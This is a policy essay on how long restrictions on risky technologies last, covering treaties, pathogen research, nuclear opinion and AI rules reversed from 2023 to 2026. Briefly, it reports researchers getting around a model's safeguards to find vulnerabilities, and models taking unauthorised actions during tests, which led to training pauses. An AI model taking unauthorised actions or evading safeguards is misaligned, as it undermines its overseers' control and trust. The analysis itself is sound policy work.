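The 1997 landmine ban is still in force, but five members near Russia have left. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland and Poland followed that summer, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026. They said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made mines necessary for their defence. The treaty requires six months' notice and a full explanation, and a country at war when the six months run out must remain a member until the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty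 does not provide for this.

After deliberation, the five governments that left the landmine treaty decided that they needed landmines despite the harm they cause. A government that felt threatened by a rival's AI could leave an AI treaty for the same reason, even if safety researchers had made little progress.

### Dangerous pathogens and inherited genes

Restrictions on biological research have mostly depended on scientists and national governments. In January 2012 influenza researchers agreed to stop experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but resumed after about a year.

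In October 2014, after several accidents at American laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It said the pause would last until it had a new policy. An advisory board studied the risks and recommended special review for the riskiest projects, and officials wrote rules based on its advice. The National Institutes of Health lifted the pause in December 2017, when the review system was ready.

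Officials lifted this restriction carefully, but that did not settle the matter. The Covid-19 pandemic began two years later, and many people suspected that it had started with a laboratory accident. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the White House had a new policy. The order also ended funding for this work in countries such as China and Iran. The new policy was due within 120 days but missed that deadline. Even when officials lift a restriction carefully, a later government can bring it back after a scare that may have nothing to do with the projects they approved.

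More than 70 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, because the changes would pass to later generations. The US ban depends on a provision in an annual spending law that forbids the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications for such trials. Congress first passed the provision in December 2015 and has kept renewing it. A House subcommittee left it out in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

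An expiry date seriously threatens a restriction only when renewal is difficult. Renewing a restriction through a spending law takes legislators almost no effort, because they have to pass the law anyway. Such a restriction can therefore persist even though it is formally one of the easiest to end, since it lapses unless Congress acts. New START, by contrast, could continue only if two hostile governments negotiated a replacement.

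Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives human genetic modification as an example of a valuable technology that countries barely pursue, even without explicit coordination. The scientist He Jiankui went to prison in China for editing the genes of embryos that became three children. The example is some evidence that a restriction can last without a world government. But parents can already avoid many inherited diseases by screening embryos, so countries give up much less by forgoing genetic modification than they would by forgoing frontier AI.

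### How many of these endings were deliberate?

| Restriction | Planned length | Actual length | How it ended | Considered lifting or breakdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling | No end date; review due by 1990 | 40 years so far | Still in force; Japan left in 2019 | Neither |
| Nuclear tests | One year at first, then extended | 2 years 10 months | The Soviet Union resumed testing | Breakdown |
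| Intermediate-range missiles | Unlimited | 31 years | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating | Breakdown |
| New START | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 15 years | Expired with no replacement | Scheduled expiry after relations broke down |
| Landmines, for the five that left | Unlimited | About 13 to 22 years | Each gave notice; the ban continues for other members | Considered exits, but no lifting |
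| US gain-of-function funding | Until a new policy was ready | 3 years 2 months | Officials lifted it under new review rules; restrictions returned in 2025 | Considered lifting |
| US bar on trials with edited embryos | One year at a time | About 11 years so far | Still in force | Neither |

The table covers a small number of well-known cases, chosen to show different kinds of ending, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of restrictions last. It may also make orderly endings look rarer than they are, because a moratorium that expired on time and caused no trouble would attract little attention. The coffee agreements, for example, ended fairly quietly once the United States no longer needed them to support its allies, though they concerned prices rather than safety.

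Even so, the table has only one case of a restriction being lifted after deliberation, by a single government that controlled its own funding. The scientists who ended their own halt at Asilomar would be a second example, and they did not need a treaty either. No group of governments in these cases jointly lifted a restriction because they agreed that the danger had passed. The whaling countries came closest. They had a scientific method that the Commission had approved, and they won one vote in 2006 by a majority of one.

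## How long public fear outlasts a technology scare

An elected government takes a political risk if it lifts restrictions on a technology that most voters still fear, even if its scientists think the danger has passed. The length of a halt on frontier AI could therefore depend partly on how long public fear lasted. Nuclear power and genetically modified food provide the longest records.

### What makes a technology frightening

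In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on questions such as whether people chose to be exposed, whether the harm was delayed, and whether one accident could kill many people. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding ratings that tend to rise and fall together, to reduce more than 50,000 ratings from 1978 and 1979 to a few underlying factors. A repeat in 1987 gave similar results.

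Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) describes the two main factors in how people perceive risk. A hazard scores high on dread if people think it is uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal, and unfair in who bears the risk. It scores high on unfamiliarity if it is new, invisible, poorly understood, or slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both.

Dread and unfamiliarity explained people's judgements of risk better than expected deaths did. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, and so did a group of students, while experts ranked it 20th. Yet both lay groups expected nuclear power to kill fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list. Dread mattered more than unfamiliarity. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government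 to regulate it.

Slovic's team averaged the ratings for each hazard, so the results explain why people fear reactors more than bicycles, but not how long a fear lasts. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed an explanation of how fear spreads. Journalists, campaigners, officials and neighbours pass on news of an accident and can make it seem more or less alarming. People then respond by protesting, suing or refusing to buy, which can cost far more than the accident did. The paper was conceptual, but some of the same researchers later compared 128 hazardous events and found that public reactions depended more on how many people had been exposed than on how many had been hurt.

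Fear can also attach to a technology's name. Researchers call it stigma when people avoid a technology, place or product because they associate it with danger, whatever the later evidence. Robin Gregory, James Flynn and Slovic described the problem in *Technological Stigma* (1995). One way to measure stigma is to ask people for the first words that come to mind. When researchers did this for an underground nuclear waste store, "dangerous" and "death" were among the most common answers, and hardly any were positive. Prices are another measure, because stigma can make a former factory site impossible to sell even when its expected value to a buyer exceeds the likely cost of cleaning it up.

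The fear people express about a technology may not show up in prices. The researcher Metz questioned whether the stigma of a waste storage site would cause large economic losses nearby, and Slovic, Flynn and Gregory replied in *Stigma happens* that his paper was full of errors. The dispute matters for AI restrictions because people may go on calling a technology dangerous long after they have become willing to use it.

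### American opinion on nuclear power

A few pollsters have asked the same questions about nuclear power for long enough to show whether fear fades. The American figures in the table come from Gallup and the Japanese ones from JAERO, a foundation that promotes knowledge of nuclear energy and works with the power companies.

| Question | Lowest | Highest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: favour using nuclear energy as one way to provide electricity | 44% (2016) | 62% (2010) | 61% (2025) |
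| US: want more emphasis on producing nuclear power | 32% (2019) | 46% (2026) | 46% (2026) |
| US: favour building a nuclear plant in their area | 34% (2001) | 45% (2026) | 45% (2026) |
| Japan: want nuclear power abolished immediately | 4.4% (2023) | 16.9% (2016) | 4.9% (2024) |

By 1994, 15 years after Three Mile Island, 57 per cent of Americans favoured nuclear power. According to Gallup (2023), support was also 57 per cent both a few days before the Fukushima accident and a year later, so any effect on this measure had disappeared within a year. Innovation News Network describes a different series of yearly surveys that recorded a significant fall after Fukushima, so the lack of change may be peculiar to Gallup's question or its timing.

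Support for nuclear power was lowest in 2016, five years after the last major accident. Riffkin (2016), in *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Oppose Nuclear Energy*, attributed this to cheap fuel, which made nuclear power seem less necessary. That explanation does not fit every poll. In 2022, when petrol prices were soaring, 47 per cent of Americans worried a great deal about energy, but only 51 per cent favoured nuclear power. By 2025 the share who worried had fallen to 35 per cent and support had risen to 61 per cent, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Support had grown fastest among Republicans, and technology companies had begun promising to buy nuclear power.

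Americans remain more cautious about a nuclear plant near home than about nuclear power in general. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 53 per cent would oppose a plant in their area, down from 63 per cent in 2001.

*2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) reports higher national support, at 77 per cent, up from about half in 1983. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, set up this survey series, and Bisconti now uses an online panel, so the level is less trustworthy than the upward trend. Only 58 per cent of respondents thought that most people in their community favoured nuclear power. Bisconti takes this gap as a sign of lingering stigma, but it could also mean that people are slow to notice when their neighbours change their minds. Either way, politicians who also underestimated public support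 for a technology might keep a restriction that most of their voters no longer wanted.

Most public opinion on nuclear power is weakly held. In 2025 Bisconti showed respondents a graph of how reliably different power stations run, and the share who opposed nuclear power fell from 28 to 15 per cent. She repeated the question right after showing the graph, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted. In 2026 she tried eight written arguments instead, and strong support rose by only three percentage points. She suspects that the arguments about safety reminded people of danger.

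### Japan and Germany after Fukushima

Japanese fear of nuclear power grew during the year after the Fukushima accident. By the spring of 2012, 70 per cent of Japanese people wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, up from 44 per cent just after the meltdowns, according to Pew Research Center's *Japanese Wary of Nuclear Energy* (2012).

Since 2013, the newspaper Asahi Shimbun has polled people in Japan on whether to restart the reactors left idle after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Support stayed at around 30 per cent for years and was 38 per cent in 2022. It first reached a majority nearly 12 years after the accident, with 51 per cent in February 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy prices, as World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* reports. Support had not grown by February 2026, when it was again 51 per cent, according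 to The Star's *Embracing a nuclear-powered future* (2026).

The wording of the question and the answers offered affect these figures a good deal. In December 2025 Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025) put support for restarts at 44.7 per cent, while another poll that month, reported by Asia Economy, put it at 64.4 per cent. In the Jiji poll, 29 per cent of respondents had no opinion. Among those who had one, 63 per cent were in favour, so the two polls may differ mainly in the share of undecided respondents.

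JAERO's *2024年度 原子力に関する世論調査* (2025) gives the clearest view of what replaced the fear. Each autumn it leaves questionnaires with 1,200 people and asks how Japan should use nuclear power in future. Between 2014 and 2024:

- The share who wanted immediate abolition fell from 16.2 to 4.9 per cent.
- The share who wanted gradual abolition fell from 47.8 to 39.8 per cent.
- The share who wanted to expand nuclear power or return to the level before the accident rose from 10.1 to 18.3 per cent.
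- The share who did not know rose from 20.6 to 33.1 per cent.

Opposition fell by about 19 points, but uncertainty grew more than support did. A third of the undecided said they did not know which information to believe. Asked what the word "nuclear" brings to mind, 55.4 per cent of all respondents still chose "dangerous", although the share who chose "untrustworthy" had returned to roughly its pre-accident level. Many Japanese people seem to have accepted restarts while still thinking of reactors as dangerous.

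German opinion also changed after energy prices rose. In June 2011 just over half of respondents to the broadcaster ARD's regular poll supported the decision to phase out nuclear power. In April 2023, as the last reactors closed, 59 per cent thought closing them was wrong and 34 per cent thought it was right. A 2025 survey for Verivox, a price-comparison company, found that 55 per cent favoured a return to nuclear power, though the questions differed.

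### Did concern about modified food fade?

The share of Europeans recorded as worried about genetically modified food fell sharply between 2010 and 2019, but the survey question also changed. In the EU's Eurobarometer surveys of 2005 and 2010, people rated how worried they were about each item in turn, and 62 and 66 per cent were worried about modified organisms in food. In 2019, people chose their main concerns from a list, and the figure was 27 per cent. Someone who disliked modified food but cared more about pesticides could count as worried in 2010 and not in 2019.

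Some of the fall in worry is probably real. Few foods on European shelves are labelled as containing genetically modified ingredients, so shoppers have had little to remind them of the issue. But a lack of reminders is different from reassurance, and the worry could return if modified foods did. The surveys are therefore a poor guide to how people would react if the restrictions ended.

### Law sometimes moved first

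Japan restarted its first reactor under the new safety rules in 2015, when only about 30 per cent of the public supported restarts. In December 2022 the government adopted a policy of using existing reactors as much as possible, two months before Asahi's polling first showed a majority for restarts. The energy crisis probably influenced this change of policy more than the shift in opinion did. Jeong's *Japanese Government's 'Consideration of New and Expanded Nuclear Power Plants'* reports that the government began considering new reactors in August 2022, when 58 per cent of voters opposed building them. nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government set a target of replacing up to five reactors by the 2040s and as many as 14 by the 2050s.

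Wisconsin repealed its ban on new nuclear plants in 2016, the year Gallup recorded its lowest US support for nuclear power. In Germany, the law lagged behind public opinion. By the time most Germans opposed the nuclear phase-out, the owners were about to start dismantling the last plants. European legislators relaxed their rules on gene-edited plants in 2026, at least 16 years after recorded worry about genetically modified food peaked.

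These cases suggest that a determined government can loosen a restriction while many people are still afraid, especially if the law lets it do so without a new vote. They also suggest that a change in public opinion does not guarantee repeal.

### Does AI fit the dread profile?

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reported that 64 per cent of adults held that view in October, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought development was too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compared five surveys that asked different questions, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

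Frontier AI has many of the features that Slovic associated with dread. The feared accident could kill a great many people, nobody could escape it by declining to use the product, and a few companies would take most of the profit. The technology is also new, and its developers do not fully understand it. Chatbots are different, because people choose to use them, can see what they produce and can stop at any time. More than a billion people now use AI, so the products are becoming familiar to many of them.

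This may or may not make people less afraid of more advanced systems. The best evidence that it does comes from people who live near nuclear plants. In a 2022 Bisconti survey, 78 per cent of them said another reactor at the nearest plant would be acceptable. But some of them may benefit from the plant's jobs and taxes, and people who disliked the plant may have moved away.

Medical X-rays suggest the opposite. Slovic's lay groups considered them fairly safe but ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk on the list, although both expose people to radiation. Patients could see what an X-ray was for and trusted the doctor who ordered it, but decades of experience with X-rays did not make them comfortable with reactors. People might likewise trust a chatbot with their tax return and still want a ban on superintelligence. The 2026 figures fit this pattern, since AI is very widely used and many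 people still fear for human survival. Pollsters could test it properly by asking the same people every year about the AI products they use and, separately, about the systems they expect.

The technology's features cannot fully explain the fear, because people in different countries react differently to much the same products. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. If lifting a worldwide halt required consensus, the most nervous countries could block it.

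### Stigma or a sensible response

On a pessimistic view, a halt would turn today's unease into stigma, especially if it began with the kind of public mobilisation Bostrom warns about. Campaigners would have spent years calling the technology a threat to everyone's children, and each safety announcement would remind people of the danger, as Bisconti suspects her arguments did. Judging by Japan, support could take more than a decade to recover even partially.

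People may instead be afraid because the danger is real, in which case they will relax when it shrinks. Someone who worries more about a small chance of catastrophe than about a steady toll of minor accidents may be reasoning well, since annual deaths are a useless measure of a disaster that could happen only once. Nuclear experts were much less worried than the public, whereas many AI researchers share the public's fear. Kunreuther and Slovic accept that stigma can sometimes benefit society by driving out harmful products. Nobody can yet say that fear of frontier AI has persisted despite evidence that such systems are safe, because that evidence does not exist.

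The nuclear record fits neither view well. Support for nuclear power in Japan recovered, which counts against permanent stigma, but it stayed low for years after regulators tightened safety rules in 2013 and rose when energy became expensive. People appear to have decided that they needed the electricity more than they feared the reactors. If opinion on AI followed the same course, voters might demand an end to a halt during a recession or an epidemic, when they badly wanted what AI could provide, whether or not researchers had made it safer.

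## How often AI rules were reversed, delayed or blocked from 2023 to 2026

Governments or companies withdrew, weakened, postponed or blocked 11 of the 16 well-known AI restrictions in the table, and four of those 11 never applied. The months in the table run from the date a restriction was announced, signed or entered into force until someone changed it, or until early December 2026 if it still stands.

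| Restriction | What it required | What happened | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI chips, October 2022 | A US licence for sales to China, which officials normally refuse | Still in force | 50 so far |
| Chips of the H200's class, October 2022 | The same | The Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case in January 2026 | 39 |
| New York City schools, January 2023 | No ChatGPT on school networks and devices | The schools chancellor withdrew it in May 2023 | 4.5 |
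| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | OpenAI had to stop using Italians' data | The regulator lifted it in April 2023 | 0.9 |
| Anthropic's pledge, September 2023 | A pause if safeguards fell behind | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 | 29 |
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Reports on the largest training runs and their safety tests | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | 15 |
| Colorado's AI law, May 2024 | Precautions against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring | The legislature delayed it, then replaced it in May 2026 | 24, never applied |
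| EU duties on high-risk AI, August 2024 | Risk controls for AI used in areas such as hiring and credit | The EU postponed them in July 2026 | 24, never applied |
| EU duties on general-purpose models, August 2024 | Documentation, and risk assessment for the most capable models | In force | 28 so far |
| California's SB 1047, August 2024 | Safety plans and a means of shutdown for the largest models | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 | 1, never applied |
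| Worldwide chip rule, January 2025 | Limits on exports of AI chips to most countries | The Commerce Department withdrew it in May 2025 | 4, never applied |
| H20 chips, April 2025 | A US licence for sales to China | The Trump administration gave way in July 2025 | 3.2 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | In force | 14 so far |
| Anthropic's newest models, June 2026 | No access for foreign nationals | The US government lifted it 18 days later | 0.6 |
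| Nudification apps, July 2026 | An EU ban, which began to apply in December | In force | 4 so far |
| New York City schools, September 2026 | No generative AI for elementary and middle school students | In force | Under 3 so far |

### Orders against a single product

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data on 31 March 2023, shortly after a leak had exposed some users' details. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, two days before the deadline for meeting the regulator's conditions. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023), OpenAI added an age check and let users keep their conversations out of training. It updated its privacy notice the day before the block ended. The regulator continued its inquiry, according to The Decoder (2023), so it let ChatGPT return without first settling every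 complaint.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model, the heavily safeguarded Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected partners. Three days later, the US government used export controls to order the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

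Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find them too. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later.

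Both halts ended quickly because officials objected to specific faults that a company could fix within weeks, and they could lift their own orders once satisfied. They did not require proof that the product was safe in every respect. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that no frontier company could release anything new if every narrow way around a safeguard were grounds for recalling a model. Such a rule would resemble the impossible standards of proof that Barnett feared.

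Some changes remained after the United States lifted its order. The new filter blocks harmless programming requests more often, and Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request.

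That month Axios described Amodei's proposal for a legal power to block releases as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. The June order shows that the US government can already use export law to take a frontier model off the market without a new statute or published reasons, and that it can lift such an order just as quickly.

### Restrictions that one office could undo

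Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests, but it did not forbid any training. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and three days later ordered agencies to review what they had done under it.

The Biden administration's last major AI rule sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the steps agencies must normally take to issue or repeal a rule. The exemption helps the government tighten controls before buyers can stock up, but also lets the next administration drop them within months.

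The US government tightened and then partly loosened its controls on chip sales to China. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to stay within the limits, but in April 2025 the government demanded a licence for it. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences. In December Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200, and the Commerce Department wrote this into its rules in January 2026, though the controls on the best chips remained.

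The H20 is also the only clear example in the table of a restriction being lifted without the restricted activity resuming. Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the quarter when the licence requirement was imposed, but only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, after the government had allowed sales again. Chinese officials had meanwhile discouraged companies from buying the chips. They might have done so anyway, since they wanted to build up Chinese chip makers, but an American ban that was imposed and lifted in three months gave Chinese buyers a good reason to look for other suppliers.

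Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut these models down completely, and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. Of all the measures in the table, it came closest to a legal duty to hold back a dangerous frontier model. Newsom objected that it selected models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

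### Laws that legislators changed before they applied

Colorado's law of May 2024 was the first broad American statute on AI in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. It would have required companies to assess the effects of their systems and take care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis, worried about the cost, called a special session in August 2025. Legislators could not agree on amendments and instead moved the start date from February to June 2026, according to Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025).

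In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn Colorado's AI law, and the US Justice Department joined the lawsuit. xAI and Colorado's attorney general then jointly asked for and received a court order under which the state would not enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) describes the order as blocking enforcement, but no judge had found the law unconstitutional.

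Legislators introduced a replacement four days later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed the bill on 14 May. The new law drops the impact assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination. People who lose a job or a loan can still ask for an explanation, correction of wrong data and human review.

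Even this version may be delayed. Its duties start on 1 January 2027, which is also the attorney general's deadline for finishing the detailed rules. In October the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties, or for the duties to be phased in. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the attorney general had offered only a promise of lenient enforcement, which would not bind anyone later.

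The EU delayed its rules even closer to the deadline. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, was due to impose duties on many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before that date. It delayed those duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products by 12 months, to August 2028.

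European officials said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Under the AI Act, companies may carry on until a duty begins, so a missing standard gives legislators a reason to postpone the duty. If a pause required companies to stop until they passed a test, however, the lack of a test would prolong the restriction.

### Anthropic's promise, and the pauses that came later

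Anthropic dropped its pledge after 29 months, but had already weakened it after about 13. As GovAI explains, the first version let Anthropic loosen its safeguards only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, which Anthropic dates to October 2024, let it do so whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

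Competition was only part of the reason for the change in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) also found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models tend to arrive before such a trial is finished. GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

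Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons. Later in 2026 it also paused some work, though no promise required it to. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions during tests, and that another leading laboratory had already revealed a similar pause. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company moved some teams to other work, and that each had to meet security criteria before going back. In this small example, a condition for lifting a restriction worked, although Anthropic both set the criteria and judged whether its teams had met them.

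On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Amodei also wrote that month that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he did not name a test for that either.

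### Rules that held and rules that came back

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law requires the largest developers to report serious incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation. They do not need approval to train or release a model, which probably helps explain why the law has survived.

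The EU has kept its duties on general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. Musk's chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of such images around the start of 2026, and the scandal created support for adding a ban to a bill meant to loosen regulation.

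Several of the abandoned restrictions returned in another form. New York City's schools chancellor withdrew the ban on ChatGPT after four and a half months, admitting that fear had led the city to overlook the technology's potential. The city imposed a new ban in September 2026. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reports that the new ban covers elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students. SB 53 revived part of SB 1047. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting requirement, but in June 2026 he signed an order that let the government vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, although companies' participation was voluntary.

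### Attempts to forbid state rules

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI rules for ten years. Supporters said the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) treats the proposal as the extreme case of a belief that countries must give up safety rules to win. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from the bill.

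The vote left states free to regulate but did not commit the senators to any particular rule. Many objected to overriding state law, and others wanted to protect existing laws on children's safety or imitations of musicians' voices. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which he probably could not have enforced under a ban.

After Congress refused to roll back state AI laws nationwide, Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge those his administration considered too burdensome. The department's intervention in Colorado followed from that policy. The order and the litigation contributed to Colorado's retreat, but the state had already delayed its law once, and a working group convened by Polis had recommended changes.

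### Which legal forms fell fastest

| Form | Reversed, weakened, postponed or blocked | Time until the change |
|---|---|---|
| Order or rule by an agency or school authority | 6 of 8 | 18 days to 39 months; median 3.6 months |
| Executive order | 1 of 1 | 15 months |
| Statute | 2 of 5 | 24 months in both cases |
| Company pledge | 1 of 1 | 29 months |
| Bill that the legislature had passed | 1 of 1 | About a month |

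Apart from the vetoed bill, restrictions imposed by agencies were reversed or blocked fastest. This is partly because export rules are exempt from the usual repeal procedure, and because an order against one product affects a single company, which will work hard to get it lifted. The count depends somewhat on how the chip controls are divided. If all the controls on sales to China count as one restriction that still stands, agencies changed 4 of their 6 restrictions, and the total changed falls from 11 of 16 to 9 of 14.

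Anthropic's pledge was the easiest restriction to end, yet it outlasted the executive order and both statutes that legislators changed. It placed little burden on the company until a model came close to a threshold, so for two years the company had no strong reason to drop it. How easily someone can lift a restriction is therefore a poor guide to how soon they will, because the burden of keeping it also matters.

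Legislators postponed or replaced two of the five statutes before companies had to comply, while the three that have started to apply are all still in force. Companies that have already paid to comply have less to gain from repeal, and opponents no longer have a deadline to organize around once a law applies. But this pattern rests on only five cases. SB 53 has applied for 11 months and the nudification ban for a few days, so their survival so far is weak evidence that such laws last.

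### Does this apply to a binding halt?

The 16 restrictions in the table are mostly ones that made news, not a random sample, and a reversal makes news more easily than a law that stays in force. American states passed roughly 100 AI measures in 2025 alone, and most attracted little attention. If the table included 100 more such laws, and legislators had repealed or weakened five of them, the share that fell would be 14 per cent instead of 69. The table also omits China's rules on public chatbots, which have applied since August 2023.

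The main difficulty is that no government in the table ordered a halt to frontier training, so nobody can calculate how often such halts end. A larger sample would not solve this. Most of the measures required paperwork, restricted particular uses or limited who could buy chips. The June order came closest because it took a frontier model away from its users, but Anthropic could keep training and selling its other models.

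The weaker rules were easy to change for reasons that might not apply to a global halt. One president or agency could lift most of them, but could not lift a treaty alone. Trump revoked Biden's order without anyone having to show that frontier AI was safe. Frontier companies also kept growing throughout this period, whereas a long halt might shrink them.

Governments dropped or delayed these rules at a time when many of them wanted faster AI development. They would agree to a global halt only if that had changed, perhaps after an accident, and the same change would make them slower to lift it. How long Biden's order lasted is therefore a poor guide to how long a global halt would last.

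These cases do affect the chance that governments impose a strict halt at all. Barnett's estimate of 10 to 50 per cent covered both whether governments would impose strict limits and whether those limits would persist. If legislators postpone duties as modest as Colorado's impact assessments, a ban on frontier training looks less likely, at least without a major scare. That lowers the first part of Barnett's estimate but provides almost no evidence about whether limits would persist.

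The cases are also evidence against an automatic ratchet. Officials tightened rules after scares over hacking and fake nude images, as the theory predicts, but they also loosened many rules within two years. For an American executive order or export rule on AI, the larger risk is that a new president or a change in trade policy ends it before the safety work is done. Biden's reporting requirement ended after 15 months, although nobody had concluded that large training runs had become safer.

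## Whether AI's economic value wears restrictions away

A halt on frontier AI could end without anyone repealing it. Many participants in the 2023 debate expected a halt to fail eventually because training would get cheaper and anyone who broke the halt could profit. Users and investors might also lobby for exceptions.

Matthew Barnett compared a country's temptation to defect from AI restrictions to the temptation to become a tax haven. Governments generally agree that they would gain from taxing capital at a high minimum rate, but a country that sets a low rate attracts money from the others. Repeated attempts to eliminate tax havens have failed. He thought AI would reward a defector far more, perhaps making it richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

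Tax havens are an imperfect comparison for countries that might allow unrestricted AI training. A small island can become a tax haven by passing a law, but it can't train a frontier model without thousands of advanced chips, which very few factories can make. Tax havens also cost their neighbours revenue, while a country that trained a dangerous model might threaten its neighbours' survival, so they would have more reason to stop it. Governments have made some progress even on tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15 per cent for large multinational companies, though the United States later won an exemption for its own companies.

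### How quickly do costs fall?

Barnett's 2023 figure for hardware, a halving of the price of computing every two to three years, now looks slow. According to *Trends in AI* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023 (range 36 to 66 per cent), doubling every 1.7 years. Most of the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips, so the trend depends heavily on one change of product.

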